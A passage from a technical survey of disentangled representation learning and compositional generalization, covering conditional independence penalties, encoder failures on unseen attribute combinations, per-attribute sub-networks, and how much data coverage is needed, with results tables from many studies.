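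*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) assumes that any combination of attribute values gives a possible image, however rare. During training, the method combines parts of one image's code with the remaining parts of another's and decodes the mixed code into a new image. One penalty applies if the new image looks unrealistic, and another if encoding it doesn't give back the mixed code. On a standard separation score from 0 to 1, the method reached 0.84 on Shapes3D and 0.46 on MPI3D, compared with 0.72 and 0.34 for the best earlier method. It may work less well on correlated data, because the realism penalty comes from an image generator trained on the same dataset. If that dataset contains no blue squares, the generator may score a correctly recombined blue square as unrealistic.

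### Forcing the parts to be independent

With a label for every attribute, a network can reserve one part of its representation, $z_k$, for each attribute $s_k$ and learn to predict the attribute from that part alone. Labels don't prevent $z_1$ from also using evidence about $s_2$, and ordinary training rewards this when the attributes are correlated and the images are noisy. A common remedy is to penalise the mutual information between the parts,

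$$I(z_1;z_2)=\sum_{z_1,z_2}p(z_1,z_2)\,\log_2\frac{p(z_1,z_2)}{p(z_1)\,p(z_2)},$$

which measures in bits how much one part reveals about the other and is zero only if they are independent.

Suppose that 45% of the faces in a dataset are smiling men, 45% are non-smiling women, and the other two combinations make up 5% each. Gender and smiling then share 0.53 bits of information. If one part of the representation, $z_1$, reveals gender and another, $z_2$, reveals smiling, they must share at least 0.53 bits too, so they can't be independent. Funke and colleagues proved that, in general, if two attributes share information and the parts encoding them share none, at least one part has lost information about its own attribute.

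The loss of accuracy can be large. If $z_1$ identifies gender perfectly and $z_2$ is independent of $z_1$, a classifier using only $z_2$ must predict "smiling" equally often for men and women. If it does so half the time, and 90% of the men smile, then at best all of its "smiling" predictions for men are correct but only a fifth of its "not smiling" predictions are, which makes 60% correct. The same holds for women, of whom 10% smile, with the answers reversed. No other rate gives a higher average accuracy over the two groups.

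The same drawback appears in the regression problem from the previous section, where a model estimates two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 from noisy measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$. If its two outputs must be independent, the best estimate of $s_1$ is $1.07x_1-0.46x_2$, which subtracts part of $x_2$ to cancel the correlation. This estimate explains 69.8% of the variance on the training distribution and 65.0% when the correlation disappears, whereas ordinary training explains 91.9% and 87.6%. At a correlation of −0.8, the independent estimate explains about 60%. The penalty makes the model worse in all three cases, including the two shifted distributions it was meant to help with.

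Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) proved how such restrictions rank in general in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*. They linearly recombine the dimensions of a representation so that each one correlates with its own attribute as strongly as the restriction allows. Their formulas give the following values for the regression problem.

| Restriction on the dimensions | Correlation of each with its own attribute | Variance explained in training (%) |
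|---|---|---|
| Each may correlate only with its own attribute | 0.50 | 24.7 |
| They must be uncorrelated with each other | 0.84 | 69.8 |
| None | 0.96 | 91.9 |

The order of the rows is the same for any correlated attributes. The restriction that reduces performance the most is also the one that sounds most like disentanglement, because it bans any correlation between the shape dimension and colour even though shape and colour are correlated in the data. But this ranking applies only to the training distribution. The unrestricted solution in the bottom row is ordinary regression, which relies on the correlation and performs worse when that correlation changes.

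The recombination is a closed formula, so it also works on networks that are already trained. Łazęcka and Szczurek applied it to three large pretrained image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT, using 2,000 images, with 20 animal categories as the attributes. The new dimensions matched the categories much better than the best original dimensions. However, common disentanglement scores ranked different versions best. In simulations, two scores improved as the researchers allowed the dimensions to correlate more, while another was better for uncorrelated dimensions. Funke and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring accuracy after the correlation between attributes has changed.

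### Independence within each value

Funke and colleagues keep the labels and change the penalty. Conditional mutual information, $I(z_1;z_2\mid s_1)$, is the mutual information between $z_1$ and $z_2$ within each group of examples that share a value of $s_1$, averaged over the groups. Gender cannot correlate with smiling among men alone, because it doesn't vary there. If the gender part still differs between smiling and non-smiling men, it must be reading the mouth. A penalty computed within the group catches this leak without penalising the correlation in the population. Training minimises

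$$\sum_k L(\hat s_k,s_k)+\sum_k I(z_k;z_{-k}\mid s_k),$$

where $L$ is the usual prediction error, $\hat s_k$ is the prediction made from $z_k$, and $z_{-k}$ stands for all the other parts.

Neural networks have no simple formula for the second sum, so Funke and colleagues minimise it by shuffling. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder on a batch of images and split each vector into one part per attribute. In the face experiment, the batch has 100 images and the vector has ten numbers.
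2. Predict each attribute from its own part with a linear classifier, and add up the errors.
3. Choose an attribute, such as gender, and sort the batch into groups by its value.
4. Within each group, keep the gender part of every image but attach the remaining parts of another image from the same group.
5. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the original vectors from the shuffled ones, given the value of the attribute.
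6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every attribute. Then update the encoder to reduce the prediction errors and to make the discriminator fail.

If even a good discriminator can do no better than chance, the parts are independent within each group. Shuffling among men leaves the share of smiling men unchanged, so the discriminator can't use the correlation to detect shuffled vectors. Shuffling the whole batch, which enforces ordinary independence, would attach many women's smile parts to men's gender parts. The shuffled vectors would then include far more non-smiling men than the originals, and the encoder could hide the difference only by discarding information.

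In the regression problem, the optimal solution can be found by hand. Let the two parts be $z_1=ax_1+bx_2$ and $z_2=cx_1+dx_2$. With a noise variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8, each attribute has variance 0.36 once the other is known, and the two conditions become

$$0.1\,ac+0.46\,bd=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.46\,ac+0.1\,bd=0.$$

Both hold only if $ac=bd=0$, so each part must depend on a single measurement, and minimising the prediction error ensures that it is the right one. The estimate of each attribute is then its own measurement divided by 1.1, to allow for the noise. This is the model from the previous section that explains 90.9% of the variance at every correlation, one percentage point less than ordinary training achieves on the training distribution.

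The same calculation shows that the penalty needs at least some training examples in which the attributes differ. If they always agree, knowing one fixes the other, and both conditions reduce to $ac+bd=0$. A model that predicts $s_1$ from $x_2$ and $s_2$ from $x_1$ then satisfies this condition and explains 90.9% of the training variance, the same as the correct model. On uncorrelated attributes, its squared error is nearly twice the variance of the attributes.

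Funke and colleagues also tried both penalties in the face experiment from the previous section, which had 10,260 training images. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions on new images for each penalty and for ordinary training.

| Training | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
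| Independent parts | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Independent within each value | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

The conditional penalty cut the error on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%. The independence penalty did almost as well on that group but misclassified about a quarter of the common faces. With the four groups weighted equally, the average error was 22.8% for ordinary training, 22.3% for the independence penalty and 15.5% for the conditional penalty. The conditional penalty still left a large gap between rare and common groups, and it roughly doubled the error on common faces. On pairs of partly covered digits, it kept accuracy nearly constant as the correlation changed.

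In these image experiments, the correlation between attributes in the training data was at most 0.9, so every combination occurred. They show better handling of rare combinations but do not test unseen ones.

### What the conditional penalty needs

The method needs attribute labels, but not for every image. Shuffling within "men" requires only the gender label, so an image without a smile label can still contribute. Funke and colleagues cut the number of labels per attribute in stages from 10,260 to 513, and the conditional penalty still did better than the alternatives when the correlation changed.

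The attributes must also have discrete values, because shuffling works by forming groups. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of attributes and values, whereas a plain independence penalty takes the same amount however many there are. Small groups are also a problem, because in a batch of 100 faces, a value that occurs in 1% of the images will often appear once or not at all, leaving nothing to shuffle.

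Finally, someone must know which correlation to distrust. A network that ignores a reliable correlation loses accuracy without any benefit, as the drop of a percentage point in the regression shows. In fairness applications, the correlation to distrust may be clear beforehand, since race, for example, should not affect a decision. Funke and colleagues suggest comparing data from several settings to find the correlations that change, but their method doesn't do this.

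*CAD-VAE* (2025) conditions on a learned code, $z_R$, instead of a label. This code sits alongside the parts reserved for the target label and the sensitive attribute, and is meant to hold the information they share. The method then penalises any other dependence between each prediction and the part reserved for the other attribute. Both predictions still use $z_R$, so these penalties alone don't stop the target prediction from relying on the shared information when the correlation changes.

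### When a label hides several kinds of example

Conditioning on a label assumes that examples with the same label are alike in the ways that matter. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, study cases where this assumption fails. In data from motion sensors, "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one person may mostly stroll while another mostly walks briskly. Among "walking" examples, pace then predicts the person, so the conditional penalty makes the network discard information about pace, which distinguishes a brisk walk from a run.

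Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, clusters the representations within each label to find such subtypes, then applies the conditional penalty within each cluster. The clustering and the separation depend on each other, so mistakes can grow. If a cluster mixes strollers with brisk walkers, the penalty erases the difference between them, and the next round of clustering has even less information to tell them apart. To counter this, CoDID learns weights for the shuffled examples that preserve the information needed for prediction. It also uses the pattern of weights to decide which clusters to split.

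The table gives accuracy for ordinary training, Funke and colleagues' method, and CoDID. In the first three datasets, the researchers built in both kinds of correlation and reversed them at test time. In the other four, the test data come from new people or new operating conditions.

| Dataset | Attribute predicted | Correlated attribute | Ordinary (%) | Funke and colleagues (%) | CoDID (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
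| Colored MNIST | Even or odd digit | Colour | 79.2 | 58.5 | 85.2 |
| Colored Fashion-MNIST | Sporty or chic clothing | Colour | 77.8 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| Canine-Background | Working dog or pet | Indoors or outdoors | 55.6 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| UCI-HAR | Activity | Person | 71.2 | 71.4 | 86.2 |
| RealWorld | Activity | Person | 64.6 | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| HHAR | Activity | Person | 80.8 | 80.2 | 88.4 |
| MFD | Type of machine fault | Operating condition | 72.7 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

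Conditioning on the label did worse than ordinary training on four of the seven datasets, including Colored MNIST, where the gap was about 21 points. Colored MNIST is deliberately hard, because "even" groups digits that look nothing alike and that the researchers correlated with colour. On the more natural sensor datasets, the label-based penalty made little difference except on machine faults.

On Colored MNIST, only the full procedure, which repeats the clustering into subtypes during training and uses the learned weights, clearly improved on ordinary training. Clustering once before training gave 79.0%, no better than ordinary training. Repeating the clustering without the learned weights gave 76.5% or 77.6%, depending on the clustering method.

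## Do disentangled representations raise accuracy on unseen combinations?

Disentangled representations raise accuracy on unseen combinations only in some experiments. In theory, a network that represents shape and colour separately should recognise a blue square after training on red squares and blue circles, because it has already seen both squares and blue. In practice, networks that separate the attributes in a single layer often do no better on unseen combinations than networks that mix them. Networks with a separate processing path for each attribute do clearly better, but they are still much less accurate on unseen combinations than on seen ones.

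### Squares that never appear on the right

In 2021, Milton Montero and four colleagues tested variational autoencoders on combinations missing from training. The models generalised when only one exact combination of attribute values was missing. They failed when a whole range was missing, such as every square in the right half of the picture, and more disentangled representations did not help.

Either half of an autoencoder could cause this. The encoder might assign the wrong code to a square on the right, or the decoder might draw the wrong picture from a correct code because it never received that code in training. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the codes to find out where the error arose.

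They first needed models that separated the attributes well. Each model received two images and an instruction naming one attribute, and had to draw the first image with that attribute copied from the second. It encoded both images, swapped part of the code and decoded the result, so the task was easy if each attribute had its own part of the code. The models they examined typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 for separation.

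| Dataset | Missing from training | What the models drew for the missing images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half | Right position, wrong shape (such as an ellipse) |
| Shapes3D | Pills in blue, purple and similar colours | Right colour, wrong shape (such as a sphere) |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in one half of the vertical range | Right height, wrong shape (such as a pyramid) |
| Shapes3D | Warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls | Correct |
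| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres on a salmon background | Correct |

The failures came from the encoder, which gave the missing combinations codes that overlapped those of familiar ones, although this shift was milder on MPI3D. To rule out the decoder, Montero and colleagues trained encoders alone, using labels, to output the true attribute values, and saw the same shift. They also trained a complete model on all the images, including the missing combinations, then froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder without those combinations. The model still failed on them.

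The last two rows of the table suggest that a combination is hard when its attributes affect the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect different pixels, so a network can learn each one from its own region of the image. Shape and position affect the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they combine. Montero and colleagues checked whether shape was hard only because it has a few unordered values. They tested a model with discrete codes for such attributes, and it also failed to draw squares on the right.

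The evidence in that study is mainly drawings and plots from typical models. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, measured accuracy instead. They chose a shape and a size, removed every image that combined them, trained a model on the rest, and trained a small classifier to predict shape and size from the model's representation. They did this for five pairs on dSprites, six on MPI3D and eight on Shapes3D. The table compares the label-free β-VAE with MTD, which uses labels to reserve part of the representation for each attribute. A score of 0 means accuracy at or below chance, and 100 means perfect accuracy.

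| Model and dataset | Shape, random test images | Shape, unseen pairs | Size, random test images | Size, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, dSprites | 82.4 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| β-VAE, Shapes3D | 96.3 | 33.0 | 96.9 | 67.7 |
| β-VAE, MPI3D | 90.5 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 3.7 |
| MTD, dSprites | 99.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MTD, Shapes3D | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| MTD, MPI3D | 99.8 | 23.3 | 95.0 | 0.0 |

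Labels made the models nearly perfect on random test images but did not improve their accuracy on unseen pairs. The best score any of the study's seven models achieved for getting both attributes right on an unseen pair was 30.3, on Shapes3D.

Some of the error may come from the classifier trained on the representation. If small squares never occur in training, the classifier can learn that a small object is not a square, even when the representation separates size and shape perfectly. Mahon and colleagues considered this unlikely because a linear classifier, which cannot learn complicated rules of this kind, usually did worse. But a linear classifier can learn a simple trend, such as a lower score for "square" as size falls, so their result doesn't fully rule out the classifier as a cause.

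### Does a better separation score predict better accuracy?

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues compared 17 learning methods in more than 2,000 models. Four of the methods aim at disentanglement. For these, the researchers froze the learned representation and trained a small network on it to predict the attributes. The other methods were ordinary supervised networks, some pretrained on large photograph collections. To test unseen combinations, the researchers removed one corner of the grid of attribute values from training, such as large objects far to the right, but kept each individual value.

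The disentanglement methods did worse on unseen combinations than the supervised networks. Nearly all models lost accuracy, most of all on the photographs in MPI3D. The models largely succeeded on Shapes3D, where the floor, the wall and the object always appear in about the same place, as in Montero's easy cases. Schott and colleagues left shape out of the held-out combinations because its values have no natural order, so they did not test the attribute that caused the failures in Montero's study.

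Even so, models with higher separation scores tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.63. When the small network on top received the true attribute values, in shuffled order and with some signs flipped, instead of the learned representation, it explained at least 99% of the variance on the test images. A separated representation is therefore enough for accurate prediction if it stays separated on the unseen images too.

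DCI, a common separation score, doesn't measure accuracy on unseen combinations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show why in *Vector-based Representation is the Key*. They built codes by hand from the true attribute values, trained linear classifiers on them, and measured both the codes' DCI scores and the classifiers' accuracy on unseen combinations.

| Code | Separation score | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
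|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| True values, rescaled and shifted differently for training and test images | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| True values, mixed by an invertible matrix | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Both changes | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Even a perfectly disentangled representation can mislead a classifier if the encoder puts new combinations in the wrong place, as Montero and colleagues saw in their encoders. A linear classifier can also work perfectly on a representation that thoroughly mixes the attributes, because it can undo the mixing as long as the mixing is the same for every image. In a related finding, *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (Redhardt, 2025) reports that when trained networks succeed on new combinations of known parts, a linear readout can recover the parts from their internal activity. This property is weaker than disentanglement because it doesn't require each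 part to have its own dimensions.

Training a model to separate attributes can also remove information. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained models without labels on 10% of the combinations in dSprites and MPI3D, then froze each model and trained linear predictors on 500 labelled images. Raising β, the strength of the penalty in a β-VAE, raised the separation scores but lowered accuracy on unseen combinations. Accuracy was usually highest at β = 0, which removes the penalty. The penalty applies to the model's ten-number code, but the layers just before and after the code often gave better predictions.

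Xu and colleagues also tested a model whose encoder converts an image into a message of up to about ten discrete symbols, from which the decoder reconstructs the image. On dSprites with 100 or 500 labels, the features the decoder computed from the message gave the best predictions. Topographic similarity, the usual measure of how much such messages combine meanings the way a language does, did not strongly predict accuracy either.

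A single number may also be too little to represent an attribute. Yang and colleagues used Xu's procedure to test four methods, each in one version that stores every attribute as a single number and another that stores it as a vector. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between the parts of the code. SAE feeds each part into a different stage of the decoder, and VCT is a transformer with one token per attribute. Each cell gives the single-number result first, then the vector result.

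| Method | Accuracy, Shapes3D | Separation, Shapes3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Separation, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.39 → 0.96 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.39 → 0.71 | 0.21 → 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.47 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.31 | 0.45 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.11 |
| SAE | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.77 → 0.88 | 0.47 → 0.33 |
| VCT | 0.58 → 0.80 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.47 → 0.48 |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, while separation fell in six. Repeating each learned number to fill a vector left accuracy unchanged, so the gain came from the extra information that a vector can hold. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no pressure towards separation, also improved as its code grew. It was better than the separating methods at classifying attributes but worse at estimating their numerical values.

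Xu's procedure is an easy test because it picks the training combinations at random. In Xu's version of dSprites, every image has 78 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one attribute. When 10% of the combinations are used for training, about eight of those neighbours are in the training set on average, and fewer than one test image in 3,000 has none there. Nearly every test image is therefore new only as a complete set of values, which puts these tests near the easy end of the similarity index $c$ from the first section.

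The studies disagree about whether separation predicts accuracy, but they also tested different things.

| Study | Unseen combinations | How the study measured success | Relation between separation and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero's 2021 study | Whole ranges of a pair of attributes | Quality of redrawn images | None |
| Schott and colleagues | One corner of the grid, never involving shape | Small network on the frozen code | Positive (0.63), varying by dataset and test |
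| Xu and colleagues | Random 90% of combinations | Linear predictor, 500 labels | None or negative |
| Mahon and colleagues | Every image with a given shape and size | Small network on the frozen code | Positive (0.11 to 0.85, depending on the score) |
| Yang and colleagues, vector codes | Random 90% of combinations | Linear predictor, 500 labels | Positive for classification, none for numerical estimates |

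Of the scores Mahon and colleagues tested, their own correlated most strongly with performance on unseen pairs. It assigns a different neuron to each attribute and measures how well that neuron alone predicts the attribute. Many common scores let one neuron stand for two attributes, and they overlook information about an attribute that is spread over several neurons. But most models in the study had near-zero accuracy on unseen pairs in dSprites and MPI3D, so the correlation comes largely from Shapes3D. A high score may help to choose between models on a dataset like Shapes3D, but it is weak evidence that any of them will work on a harder one.

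### Later layers can undo the separation

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed the encoder from the problem. Their network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, on separate input units and has to draw an $N\times N$ image with a soft round spot at that position. The brightness of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ is

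$$e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2+(v-y)^2}{2s^2}}=e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2}{2s^2}}\cdot e^{-\frac{(v-y)^2}{2s^2}},$$

where $s$ sets the width of the spot. The right-hand side is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal stripe, so the task has a simple compositional solution. In training, the spot appeared everywhere except in a large square region in the centre. Every $x$ and every $y$ therefore occurred, and the input was perfectly separated.

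Given a position inside the missing region, the network still failed to draw a single spot. It drew several, some in the correct column and some in the correct row. Its output was close to an overlay of training images that shared either the requested $x$ or the requested $y$. In effect, it treated two inputs as similar if they matched in either coordinate, although drawing a single spot requires a match in both. The failure occurred with four encodings of the coordinates and with both convolutional and fully connected networks.

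Liang and colleagues then looked for the layers where the separation disappeared. At each layer, they measured how the activity changes when $x$ moves slightly and when $y$ moves slightly. If the two changes are perpendicular, the layer keeps the coordinates apart. Their score for this separation fell with depth, and the representation was strongly distorted in the region missing from the training data. They argue that this happens because the possible inputs form a complete square while the training images form a square with a hole, and fitting one to the other bends the representation in ways that mix the coordinates.

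The researchers found two remedies, both of which make the network draw each coordinate separately in image space. One gives every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ its own learned $N\times N$ picture, which later layers combine. By itself, this design gave the lowest error on seen positions but the highest on unseen ones, because the pictures still let the network memorise. They then added a penalty that limits each picture to a few basic row and column patterns, and another that discourages patterns tied to particular positions. The first penalty alone helped only slightly, while the second alone helped a lot but raised the error on seen positions. With both penalties, the pictures turned into stripes, the error on unseen positions was lowest and the error on seen ones stayed low.

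The other remedy keeps the network unchanged and adds training images of single stripes, one for each value of $x$ and one for each value of $y$. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross, the sum of two stripes, at unseen positions. After some additional training on spots outside the missing region, the network drew proper spots inside that region. The number of images needed to locate the spot correctly 90% of the time grew roughly as the cube of the image width $N$ when training used spots alone, and in proportion to $N$ when it included stripes.

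This may also explain a success that Montero and colleagues reproduced from earlier work, in which a model trained only on circles outside the middle of the picture generalised to circles in the middle. The model's decoder copies the code to every pixel and attaches that pixel's coordinates, so it works in image space from the start. The missing region was also fairly small. The same decoder failed when the images contained both triangles and squares and only the squares were missing from the middle.

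Another approach changes how the network combines separated attributes. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) stores an object as a sum of products, each tying a value ("red") to its attribute ("colour"). Its version of attention, the operation transformers use to look up information, finds objects with a given value and then extracts one named attribute from them. On held-out combinations of dSprites attributes, one such layer had lower error than one layer of ordinary attention or a residual layer, including when two attributes interacted. The experiments tested only single layers, with the separated attributes supplied by hand, so they don't show whether the method works on images.

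### A separate path for every attribute

Liang's spot has two known coordinates, but for real images with more attributes, the most direct way to keep the attributes apart is to train a complete sub-network for each one. Each sub-network receives the whole image, but only errors on its own attribute change its weights. In a large comparison by Camposampiero and colleagues, networks built this way beat ConvNeXt, the strongest single-network design, by 21.4 points on unseen combinations, averaged over the datasets. Training single networks for up to 240 times as many steps didn't close the gap.

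Sub-networks are expensive, because their total size grows with the number of attributes. Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs), which the same researchers propose, share most of the weights:

1. Each attribute has its own first convolutional layer, which extracts features from the image.
2. A shared network, which contains nearly all the weights, processes each attribute's features in a separate pass.
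3. Each attribute has its own final layer, which predicts its value.

An error in predicting shape changes the shared network and the first layer for shape, but not the first layer for colour. In an ordinary network, errors on all attributes change the same early layers.

The table gives results on four of the six datasets at $c=1$, the hardest compositional test. All three designs start from ResNet-18.

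| Design | MPI3D (%) | I-RAVEN (%) | Cars3D (%) | CLEVR (%) | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 41.6 | 11.3 | 33.9 | 24.7 | 0% |
| AIN | 54.0 | 66.2 | 43.9 | 54.3 | 6.4% to 16% |
| One sub-network per attribute | 70.8 | 76.1 | 46.7 | 54.0 | 300% to 600% |

Camposampiero and colleagues report that AINs improve accuracy by 23.43% on average. This must mean percentage points, because the average gain over these four datasets is 26.7 points, while the average relative gain is above 160%. On these datasets, AINs achieve about four fifths of the gain from full sub-networks. The size range reported for sub-networks seems to be their total size relative to one network, since three to six copies add only 200% to 500%. AINs save much less computation than memory, because the shared network runs once for each attribute.

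Neither design guarantees separation, because a sub-network with its own weights can still use evidence from the wrong attribute. If "blue" and "cube" are both reserved values in the $c=1$ test, no blue object in training is a cube. The shape sub-network also receives colour information, so it can learn to treat blue as evidence against a cube. Preventing this would require something like the conditional penalty from the previous section, which needs at least some examples of each combination. Both designs also need a label for every attribute.

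### Attributes and objects in photographs

Attributes are harder to isolate in photographs, because "wet" looks different on a dog and on a road. Recent systems for recognising attribute–object pairs start from CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text in the same space. One of these, Troika, splits the image features into separate branches for the attribute, the object and the pair, and compares each branch with matching text. He, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *FlowComposer* that the attribute branch also carries information about the object, and vice versa. As Troika trains, its accuracy on seen pairs rises while its accuracy on unseen pairs steadily falls.

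FlowComposer adds two small networks to such a system. One predicts the direction from the image's attribute features to the text for the correct attribute, and the other does the same for the object. A third network, the composer, chooses how much of each direction to use:

$$\hat v_{\text{pair}}=\hat a\,\frac{\hat v_{\text{attribute}}}{\|\hat v_{\text{attribute}}\|}+\hat b\,\frac{\hat v_{\text{object}}}{\|\hat v_{\text{object}}\|}.$$

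Moving the image's pair features in this direction should bring them close to the text for the correct pair, even if that pair never occurred in training. To test whether the separate directions matter, He and colleagues replaced them with one network that learns the direction for the whole pair. In another version, they kept the attribute and object networks but still learned the pair's direction directly. MIT-States contains objects in various states, and UT-Zappos contains shoes labelled by material and type.

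| Design | MIT-States, seen (%) | MIT-States, unseen (%) | UT-Zappos, seen (%) | UT-Zappos, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troika alone | 49.3 | 52.5 | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| One direction learned for the pair | 50.9 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 60.1 |
| Attribute, object and pair directions, all learned | 51.0 | 48.7 | 70.1 | 60.6 |
| Attribute and object directions, joined by the composer | 51.5 | 53.2 | 71.1 | 74.9 |

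Removing the separate directions lowered accuracy on unseen pairs by 5.2 points in MIT-States and 14.8 points in UT-Zappos, while accuracy on seen pairs hardly changed. Using the separate directions together with a learned pair direction recovered almost none of the loss. A pair direction learned from seen pairs fits those pairs but transfers badly to unseen ones, whereas separate directions can be learned for every attribute and object because they all occur in training. However, the complete method beat Troika alone on unseen pairs by only 0.7 points in MIT-States and 1.5 points in UT-Zappos, and by 5.0 points in C-GQA.

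He and colleagues used the remaining leakage instead of trying to remove it. They also trained the attribute network to predict the correct attribute from the object branch's features, and the object network to predict the correct object from the attribute branch's features. This raised the area under the curve of seen against unseen accuracy from 45.8 to 46.8 on UT-Zappos and from 23.3 to 23.5 on MIT-States. Unseen accuracy rose by 0.2 points on MIT-States and did not change on UT-Zappos. The small gain is consistent with the branches still sharing information, but it may also come from attributes and objects that tend to occur together in the training photographs.

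## Which data are worth collecting?

Disentanglement separates the attributes inside a network but does not supply the combinations missing from its training data. Those can be collected, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations, and if a robot needs ten demonstrations of each, that makes more than 10,000 recordings. Anyone who can't record that many has to choose between more examples of familiar combinations and examples of new ones, and then decide which new ones. In experiments on images and robots, adding new combinations consistently works better. A small, well-chosen set sometimes works nearly as well as every combination, but this depends on how strongly the attributes interact.

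### More images or more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, compares the two options on images with two labelled attributes. Each attribute has $n$ values, and each value occurs in $k$ training combinations, so the training set covers $nk$ of the $n^2$ possible combinations. With $n=3$ and $k=2$, six combinations are used for training and the other three for testing. The researchers trained a 50-layer residual network from scratch for each setting. Their scores are optimistic because they used the unseen combinations to choose when to stop training.

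With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the networks were nearly perfect on seen combinations and much worse on unseen ones. On Colored MNIST, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 points. In every dataset, however, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 points. This pattern is consistent with the network learning the easier attribute properly and using it as a shortcut to guess the harder one.

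More images of the same combinations did not close the gap. Quadrupling the training set, to 30,000 images on two datasets and as many as 120,000 on two others, left accuracy on unseen combinations 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. But this experiment set $k=1$, so each colour always came with the same shape, and no number of such images could have taught the network to tell the two attributes apart. Extra images also didn't help in a better test, which repeated the experiment on the MPI3D photographs with $k=2$.

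Training on more combinations raised accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 training images in both cases, this accuracy rose on Colored MNIST from 66.0% when training covered 40% of all combinations to 95.1% when it covered 80%. On FunnySprites, a set of irregular coloured shapes, it reached only 80.1% at 92% coverage. A vision transformer scored 66.0% there, and doubling its training images lowered the score to 57.3%.

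Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on every combination to find out whether the networks' representations contained each attribute. They then measured additivity, the extent to which an image's representation is the sum of one vector for its shape and another for its colour, using $R^2$, the share of the variation between representations that such a sum accounts for. As coverage grew, the networks passed through three phases.

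| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Additivity | Unseen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Attributes mixed | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | Emerging | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | 100% | $R^2$ above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the representation already contains both attributes, but a classifier trained on the seen combinations still misclassifies 20% to 40% of examples from unseen ones. Image generators seem to follow a similar curve. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that accuracy on held-out pairings of colour and shape rose from 38.4% at 25% coverage to 100% at 75%.

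The number of values matters as well as the share of filled cells. When Uselis and colleagues kept $k$ fixed and raised $n$, accuracy on unseen combinations rose even though coverage, $k/n$, fell. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain from extra values. Its images show three to ten objects, and a transformer has to fill in a missing word in a description of the scene, such as the shape of the small red object. In training, cubes and cylinders each came in only some colours, and the test used the remaining pairings.

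With 8 colours, the transformer named nearly every shape correctly on seen pairings but almost none on unseen ones, far below the 33% expected from random guessing. Training on more images made the results on unseen pairings slightly worse. With 216 colours, which divide the same colour range more finely, unseen accuracy rose by up to 89 points. Training on about 19,000 images with 216 colours gave much better results than training on all 75,000 with 8.

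Unseen accuracy was higher when the training set had less mutual information between shape and colour (correlation −0.79), meaning that one attribute revealed less about the other. At similar levels of mutual information, more colours still gave better results. Limited memory capacity was a poorer explanation. If 216 colours helped by exceeding what the network could memorise and so forcing it to treat shape separately, a smaller network should also have done better with 8 colours. Instead, shrinking it lowered unseen accuracy, and enlarging the network trained on 216 colours raised it.

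A change in the data can raise accuracy on one attribute and lower it on another. When del Río and colleagues limited each image to three colours in the same study, accuracy on unseen combinations rose by up to 14.8 points for shape and fell by up to 14.3 points for colour.

### Two combinations per value

Covering three quarters of a grid is out of reach when there are many attributes. But once a representation is additive, each further combination is almost free. Suppose images with colour $i$ and shape $j$ have the representation $r_{ij}=a_i+b_j$ on average, and the training set contains two combinations for every value:

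| | circle (1) | square (2) | triangle (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (1) | seen | seen | unseen |
| green (2) | unseen | seen | seen |
| blue (3) | seen | unseen | seen |

The representation of a red triangle, cell (1,3), then follows from three seen cells:

$$r_{13}=r_{12}-r_{22}+r_{23},$$

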